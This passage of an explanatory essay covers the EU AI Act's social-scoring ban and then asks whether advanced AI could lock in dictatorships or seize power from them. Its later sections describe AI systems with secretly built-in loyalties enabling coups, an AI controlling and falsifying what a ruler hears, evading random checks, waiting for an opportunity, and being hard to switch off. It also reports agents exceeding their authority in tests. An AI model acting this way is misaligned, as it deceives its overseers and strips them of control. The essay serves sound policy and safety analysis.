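Robodebt had ended more than two years before the royal commission started. The commission established who had known what, and its evidence helped the victims get more compensation. This may deter officials elsewhere, but there is no good way to measure how much.

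### What the EU ban covers

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act cite both the Dutch childcare scandal and SyRI in explaining the ban on social scoring. The ban, in Article 5(1)(c), applies only if an AI system scores people over a period of time and the score leads to them being treated badly, either in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate or in a part of life unrelated to the one the data came from. The score can use inferred or predicted characteristics as well as known facts.

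The ban does not cover a one-off rating from a single setting. The score does not have to be the only cause of the treatment, so an agency can't avoid the ban by having an employee sign each decision if the score played a large enough part in it. The ban can also apply before anyone has been harmed, if the system can produce such treatment or is meant to. It does not normally cover scores for companies, so most of China's corporate credit evaluations would fall outside it.

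One example of a banned system in the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices is a welfare agency's tool that estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or a person's internet connection. Fraud detection that uses relevant transaction data remains legal. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

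A model like the Dutch tax authority's would probably be banned today, because it used nationality and led to ruinous penalties. A European version of Robodebt probably would not be banned, even though Robodebt harmed more than ten times as many people, because dividing a year's income by 26 is hardly AI and income is plainly relevant to benefits. Smart Check would probably be legal too, but as a "high-risk" system it would be subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties for systems of this kind until December 2027, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

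### Enforcement so far

Authorities have been able to enforce the ban on social scoring since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that none has announced any action under it. The EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act on 29 August 2026. They went to developers of these models and concerned safety, transparency and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. National authorities are responsible for most other systems, presumably including a city's welfare model.

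Violating one of the Act's bans can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives these limits for the newest ban, which took effect in December 2026. Each member state decides how far the fines apply to its own public bodies, so a government agency may risk less than a company.

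The lack of cases could mean that the ban has deterred agencies from using such systems, or that nobody has looked very hard for violations. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the EU now has tools for complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be more useful here, because people who don't know they have been scored rarely complain.

### Did Europe ban something that China doesn't do?

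Some legal scholars argue that the EU's ban on social scoring rests on a mistaken picture of China. The 2021 draft applied only to public authorities and to scores of people's "trustworthiness", which sounded like the single national score that many Europeans believed China had. The final text dropped both limits. Critics say its terms are very vague, because almost anything people do is "social behaviour" and whether two parts of life are "unrelated" is a matter of degree. Depending on how judges read those words, the ban could cover a great many ordinary ratings or almost none. China joined a United Nations pledge with language against social scoring, presumably because it did not think the description fitted its system.

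The critics are right that China has no national score, but the conclusion that there was nothing to ban would be harder to defend. Meritown lowered people's grades for lawful petitions. The Dutch tax authority did serious harm without copying anyone, so European cases alone can justify the ban.

Their complaint about vagueness is stronger. One remedy they propose is to publish lists of the data a score may use and the consequences it may have, as China has done to try to restrain local officials. An official could then check a plan against the lists before buying the software. But the lists would make models less accurate if they excluded useful data, and a government that writes the lists can add more permitted data and consequences.

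### Countries without independent courts

Officials in any government, democratic or not, may hide a legal problem from a superior who wants savings, and the superior may prefer not to ask. These habits kept Robodebt going, and they would probably last longer where nobody can sue, publish the evidence or vote the government out.

An authoritarian government can stop a system faster than a democracy can, if its leader wants to. Beijing dropped much of its zero-Covid apparatus within weeks, without waiting for a judge. Such a government also avoids the refund bill that made Robodebt so awkward to end, which existed only because Australians could claim their money back. Whether a failed system persists in a dictatorship may therefore depend less on legal costs than on whether the leader hears about the failure and minds it.

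An authoritarian ruler is most likely to mind errors that hurt him. China's central government installed its own air monitors because false readings had misled Beijing, but a wrong deduction from a citizen's score misleads nobody important. The citizen might get it corrected through something like China's credit repair, but that process often goes through the office that made the entry, and it fixes one record at a time, as the Australian tribunal did. A ruling from an international court would not necessarily help either, as Nikolay Glukhin found after he won his case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights.

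A ruler who allows no free press could still copy some of Amsterdam's methods, such as running pilots, keeping the old staff until the results are in, and setting in advance a standard for stopping. It would be harder to find someone to apply that standard. Groot Wassink expected other parties to criticise him over a biased pilot, but an official in Irena's city would probably expect trouble for reporting the bias.

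## Arguments that advanced AI could entrench a regime or act against it

Writers on advanced AI make two claims about dictatorships. One is that AI could make a regime permanent (a form of lock-in) by replacing the people whose cooperation every ruler has needed. The other is that AI could take power from the ruler who relies on it. People often conflate these claims because both begin with a ruler handing more of the state to software, but they make opposite assumptions about whether the software will obey him indefinitely. Neither outcome has happened, so the only way to judge the claims is to examine each of their premises.

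### Why totalitarian regimes have been short-lived

A totalitarian state tries to control nearly every part of its people's lives. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan examines whether such a state could last indefinitely. None has come close so far. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. In an extract on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or have ended early by accident, in ways future dictators could learn to avoid.

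He thinks the answer depends mainly on succession. A totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. As long as free countries exist, future leaders learn about them and tend to become demoralised.

Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither estimate deserves much weight. A list of what brings regimes down is more useful. According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance or failed succession. Dictators more broadly also fall when their own generals overthrow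 them or soldiers refuse to shoot. AI would have to deal with all of these threats to make a regime permanent.

### A successor that never changes its mind

The most detailed case that AI could solve the succession problem is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (October 2022, according to Forethought's *Carl Shulman*). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that competently pursue them, for millions of years or longer.

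Storing the goals would be the easy part, because digital copies can preserve a ruler's instructions more faithfully than any royal family has. Suppose a ruler keeps three copies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting a given line in any year. If a program compares the copies every year and restores the majority version, it loses the line only when two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million. With seven copies, it falls to about one in 30 billion.

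Applying a ruler's instructions to new situations is harder than preserving them. A perfect record of what he wanted in 2026 doesn't settle what he would have wanted in 2126, about a technology or an enemy he had never heard of. Finnveden and his colleagues would answer that an AGI could reason about new cases from the ruler's point of view, and that engineers or other programs could compare it with an earlier copy if they suspected that it had drifted. This would work if the ruler's wishes were consistent and the AI shared them. But nobody currently knows how to guarantee that an AI shares anyone's goals, and it would be harder for an AI to learn a ruler's wishes if he had contradicted himself for decades.

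Their paper is also about what would be possible, not whether anyone will do it. Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he calls his main discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*.

A regime can also survive succession without AI. Power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice, even though the country borders a much freer and richer one. Kim Jong Un also reportedly went to school in Switzerland. His case counts against Caplan's view that contact with free societies demoralises successors, though one family is limited evidence.

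### Coups without conspirators

A general needs other officers' help to overthrow a ruler, and the ruler needs loyal officers to stop him. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group could seize power without many people's help. The paper describes three ways this could happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader instead of the law, someone could secretly build a loyalty into them, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

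The paper is mostly about coups in democracies, but a dictator could use the same means to stay in power. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who studies lock-in, traces several routes from an AI-enabled coup to totalitarian rule. These include open and secret loyalties, better surveillance, and AI that engineers have successfully trained to hold bad values. The researcher concedes that there has been little empirical work on any of this.

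One objection is that the ruler would still depend on an elite, just a different one, because somebody has to train the models, run the data centres and supply the chips. There are far fewer of these people than there are army officers, so he could pay them well and watch them closely, but each of them could do more damage. In an extreme case of capture, an engineer who hides a secret loyalty in the software might bring the whole army with him, whereas a disloyal colonel brings one regiment.

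Suppose ten commanders guard the capital and a coup needs six of them. If each has a 20% chance of joining and they decide independently, the chance that at least six join is about 0.6%. The ruler then replaces them with ten copies of one AI model, which has a 2% chance of containing a secret loyalty to somebody else. Each AI commander is ten times less likely to betray him than a human one. But if one betrays him they all do, so the chance of a successful coup rises to 2%, about three times what it was.

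The numbers are invented, and the human figure is probably too low, since officers tend to join a coup once they see others joining. Using models from several suppliers would reduce the danger if their flaws were unrelated, but the flaws may be related because developers train on much of the same data and copy each other's methods.

### Soldiers and taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they need them. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, so it can't treat them or their families too badly, and some of them may refuse orders. Romania's army changed sides the day after the crowd jeered Ceaușescu. AI could weaken this check on the state by automating much of the work of police and soldiers.

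How much protection people would lose if AI replaced human soldiers depends on how likely those soldiers are to refuse orders to fire on them. In Iran in January 2026, human security forces fired heavy machine guns into crowds. AI soldiers would make little difference to a regime whose human soldiers already obey such orders. They would matter more to a ruler who is unsure of his soldiers and may make concessions because of it.

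Taxes give people another kind of leverage over their government. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. In a hypothetical example, a government raises 80 of its 100 units of revenue from people's work, and a general strike that halves this income takes away 40 units. If AI companies come to supply 90 units and people's work only 10, the same strike takes away 5, and the government can hold out until the strikers go hungry.

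The comparison with oil is weak because oil stays in the ground whoever governs, while data centres, at least for now, need foreign chips, skilled staff and a great deal of electricity. The owners of the AI companies might gain the leverage that the strikers lost. A ruler could nationalise the companies but would then need to run them.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that some remedies could make this worse. If the state uses the proceeds of AI to support people who lose their jobs to it, they gain another reason not to offend the state. In Irena's city, grade B currently means she loses priority for a flat. If her whole income came from the city, she could lose far more.

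### The rest of the world

The free neighbours Caplan describes would still exist if one dictatorship automated its army. They could use AI too, and their citizens' lives would still make the dictatorship look bad. The feedback between police contracts and the surveillance industry in China might help the regime control its population, but it wouldn't protect the regime from a stronger foreign power.

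So this premise also requires either a world government or a lead in AI so large that nobody else can threaten the state that has it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept a version of this condition. The very long-lived institution they describe must be able to defend itself against every outside threat, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up.

Caplan warns that well-meaning people who want a world government to manage global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for a worse danger, totalitarianism. His warning applies to proposals for a single world authority over AI, but it applies less to an agreement between independent governments, because each could still refuse to go along.

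### Long-lived and permanent regimes

Suppose a regime has a 1% chance each year of falling in a succession crisis, 1.5% of falling to a coup, 0.5% because soldiers refuse to put down an uprising, and 0.5% because of outside pressure. These risks add up to about 3.5% a year, which gives the regime a 17% chance of lasting fifty years. If AI removed every risk except outside pressure, that chance would rise to 78%, and someone born under the regime would probably live under it for most of her life.

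Its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be below 1%. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a regime would need an annual risk of falling, from all causes, of less than 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. These figures assume a constant risk, though real regimes may become safer or more fragile with age. AI could therefore make dictatorships last much longer without making any of them permanent. The arguments about soldiers, officers and taxes mostly support the claim that dictatorships could last longer. A permanent regime would also have to solve succession almost perfectly and have no serious rival, and the evidence for both is much weaker.

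### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh leave out most of what societies do and treat technology as the force that drives everything else. He says both papers describe feedback that increases the danger but not feedback that would limit it, such as organised opposition, and that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

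He adds that people respond to what they believe about AI as well as what it does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, possibly before it exists.

This idea applies well to an autocrat's court, although Jedlička doesn't apply it there. Generals who expect machines to replace them in five years have a reason to act now, while they still command troops, so automating the army to prevent coups could provoke one. A careful ruler might automate slowly or start with the units he trusts least, but the officers in those units would be the most likely to notice.

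Jedlička's criticism of Kulveit and colleagues goes a little too far. They do ask why people wouldn't notice and organise, and answer that pressure in one area undermines resistance in another, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence the politicians who might stop them. He is right that they argue resistance could fail without showing that it would. But his own examples come largely from open societies, where people can organise without being arrested. Iran offers him some support, because many women there kept defying the headscarf rules despite the cameras, but they faced apps and police officers, not an automated army.

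### The ruler as the weak point

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the best-known argument that AI could take power from a dictator. According to SuperSummary's guide to his 2024 book *Nexus*, he considers dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". In a passage that Newwz Space reproduces, he writes that an AI's easiest route to power would be "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius".

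The Roman emperor Tiberius moved to the island of Capri in AD 26 and left much of the government to Sejanus, the commander of his guard. Sejanus controlled who and what reached the emperor, so he could choose which plots Tiberius heard about. Harari argues that a program could control what a ruler hears in the same way. The ruler would bring it in himself for protection from his own ministers, so it would not need to break out of a laboratory.

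Harari thinks this danger is greater in a dictatorship because an AI would need to win over only one person. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still meet opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. *AI futures* (2026), a blog commentary on *Nexus*, also suggests that centralised systems like those of Russia and China are more likely to let AI run things.

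Dictators are rarely as isolated as this argument suggests. They have rival ministers and security services, each with a motive to expose the others' mistakes, and an AI that favoured one would make enemies of the rest. Democracies do not always correct their systems quickly either, as Robodebt shows. Still, ministers are a weak check on an AI if they depend on the same system for their information, or if the ruler bought it to spy on them.

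The argument holds only if the ruler delegates important decisions to the AI, its aims differ from his, his information passes through it, and he cannot correct it in time.

### Giving decisions away

A ruler could hand power to AI gradually. He might ask it to rank the week's threats, then to draft orders, and finally to send routine orders itself because he signs them all anyway. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states, savings on staff and the promise of tighter control to push governments this way. They write that AI officials, "if successfully controlled", would not form rival power bases, take bribes or defy their superiors out of conviction. A dictator's safety would therefore depend entirely on whether the AI stayed under control.

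People could also lose control of a system that nobody would call an AI ruler. Cristianini and Scantamburlo define a social machine as a system in which people and technology together do something that neither could easily do alone. Post offices and assembly lines are examples. A social machine is *autonomous* when it pursues a goal of its own and none of the people taking part can determine what it does. An assembly line isn't autonomous, because it can't react to a change without new instructions. One example of an autonomous social machine is a video site's recommendation system, which learns from millions of viewers who only want something to watch and steers them towards whatever keeps them watching.

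Cristianini and Scantamburlo suggest that the next generation of dictators might look like an efficient system that scores everyone and hands out incentives, with no visible strongman. But they also write that whoever sets the rules for calculating the score can steer everyone in the system. If a dictator can still change those rules, he remains in control, and the system is autonomous only from the people it scores. He loses control only when changing the rules no longer works, or would do him more harm than he will accept.

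### Aims that differ from the ruler's

An AI could work against its owner without having ambitions of its own. The experiments with chatbots and proxies have already shown that a program can raise the score it was given while defeating the purpose behind it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe a version of this problem, a "drifting value function", that could occur without advanced AI when a system rewards people for how they compare with others.

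Suppose that each year a security service promotes whichever of its ten district chiefs reports the most threats. All of them start at around five. One reports six and gets promoted, so the next year a rival reports seven. By the tenth year the winner reports fifteen. The ruler believes the danger has tripled and gives the service more money and more power to arrest people, though nobody has plotted against him and no one told the chiefs to report more. If a program rather than a committee sets the budgets from these reports, the rise could happen faster, with fewer people able to question it.

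Harari's argument, however, depends on more than this kind of drift. To act as Sejanus did, software would have to pursue an aim over months, understand the ruler well enough to deceive him, and hide what it was doing. A bad budget formula does none of these things, so it can weaken a ruler but not replace him.

### Controlling what the ruler hears

In one scenario in *Nexus*, an AI system wakes a dictator at night to tell him that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to strike first. If he trusts the system, it can get rid of anyone. If he doesn't and the warning is true, he dies. He can't spend a week investigating, and he can't ask the minister.

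The ruler could test the system's accuracy in quieter times by having trusted officers check some of its reports. If the system falsifies one report in twenty and the officers check fifty at random, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one false report. If it falsifies only one in ten thousand, their chance is 0.5%. Random checks are therefore unlikely to catch a system that falsifies only the few reports that matter. Checking all of the most important reports would work better, but those are also the reports that officers have the least time to check.

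Tiberius's case gives some support to the other side. According to the historian Josephus, his sister-in-law Antonia warned him about Sejanus in a letter, and this one channel outside Sejanus's control was enough. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31. A modern dictator who wanted the same protection would need people who could reach him without going through the software and who weren't too afraid to bring bad news, but repression tends to make such people rare.

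### Switching it off

According to SuperSummary, Harari also stresses that threats don't work on bots. But a ruler needs fear to control a general because he lacks the options he has with software, which he can copy, test on many simulated plots, retrain or delete.

These options help only if he knows that something is wrong. *AI futures* gives Harari's example of Facebook and YouTube algorithms that encouraged genocide in Myanmar. Many people raised the alarm, but no warning came from the algorithms themselves, so a state that has replaced its inspectors with software may have nobody left to warn it.

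Deleting the system could also be dangerous for the ruler. If it runs the payroll, the police radio and the air defences, switching it off leaves him exposed until someone rebuilds the old institutions, and his enemies may attack before then. The system is then entrenched because he can't safely remove it. He could prevent this by keeping the old staff in place, but he would then pay for both the staff and the system and lose much of the saving.

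Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which AI systems follow their instructions, none seizes power and nobody tries to switch them off. Leaders rely on the systems for advice on what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until high-level decisions have little to do with citizens "and even politicians". An autocrat in that position might keep the trappings of office for life. It would be hard to tell whether he had lost power, because he might be approving what he would have chosen anyway, and rulers have always approved most of what their officials propose. A fairer test would be whether the state still does what he wants when he disagrees with the advice.

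### What today's systems are

The scoring and policing systems that outsiders have been able to examine are mostly databases, fixed rules and classifiers. None of them could run a ministry or plan a coup, and people still make the important decisions. Cristianini and Scantamburlo say that China's social credit system is not an autonomous social machine, since its blacklists record a yes-or-no decision and no algorithm automatically imposes the penalties.

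This limits how far the existing record can support arguments about more capable AI, though it doesn't refute them. Even in Xinjiang, mass repression depended on a very large staff. The limits of prediction are also a reason to doubt that a regime could soon stop every protest before it starts.

There is more direct evidence for autonomous action than for the rest of the takeover argument. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had exceeded the authority given to them, mostly during tests or training. It is therefore unreasonable to assume that a government's agents would always follow their orders. Overthrowing a government would be much harder, because it would take sustained planning against people trying to prevent it. There is also no public evidence that a dictator has given an AI agent the kind of access that Sejanus had.

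### Can both claims be true?

The same AI can't be perfectly loyal to a ruler and also overthrow him. People who expect rulers to have completely reliable AI soon should therefore worry more about lock-in, and less about takeover, than people who expect AI to remain hard to control.

Advanced AI could entrench a regime and then act against it. To use AI against his generals, a ruler has to give it weapons and access and remove the people who could have stopped it. If it later turns out to have other aims, he will already have done most of what it needed to act against him. If the AI could have kept power but handed it to the ruler instead, that would be real evidence of its loyalty in that situation, but not proof that it would stay loyal. It might behave differently after an update, or once the ruler tries to replace it.

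The AI takeover that Harari warns dictators about also wouldn't necessarily free their subjects. If the AI kept the police, the files and the scores, Irena would have the same grade under a different ruler, and the new regime could be harder to remove than the old one because it would have no ageing leader.

The earlier example can show how distrust affects lock-in. Suppose AI removes all four of the old risks, which added up to 3.5% a year, but has a 0.2% chance each year of acting against the regime. The regime's chance of lasting fifty years rises from 17% to 90%, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is only about 14%. A small amount of unreliability therefore hardly matters to a ruler thinking about his own lifetime, but it makes a permanent regime unlikely.

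### Whether rulers will hold back

Given those numbers, a selfish ruler would delegate almost everything. But he can't know that the risk is 0.2%. If it were 5% a year, more than all the old risks combined, there would still be a 60% chance of ten years passing without trouble. He could easily take those years as proof that the system was safe, but an AI waiting for a better opportunity would also cause no trouble.

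Many rulers have kept several rival armies and intelligence services so that no commander could overthrow them alone. They could divide AI systems in the same way, keep people in charge of weapons, and prevent any one program from both reporting threats and acting on them. Each of these measures would protect rulers from their AI, but would also preserve some of the human cooperation they might have hoped to do without. Rulers who kept human officers at missile bases, for example, would still have to worry about those officers' loyalty.

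A ruler may not be free to choose whether to delegate to AI, though. Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers who resist handing work to AI will lose out to those who don't. A ruler who expects a coup this winter, or a war with a neighbour whose army is already automated, may accept a danger ten years away. Rulers who feel secure can be more careful, so the most frightened ones will probably delegate first and with the least testing.
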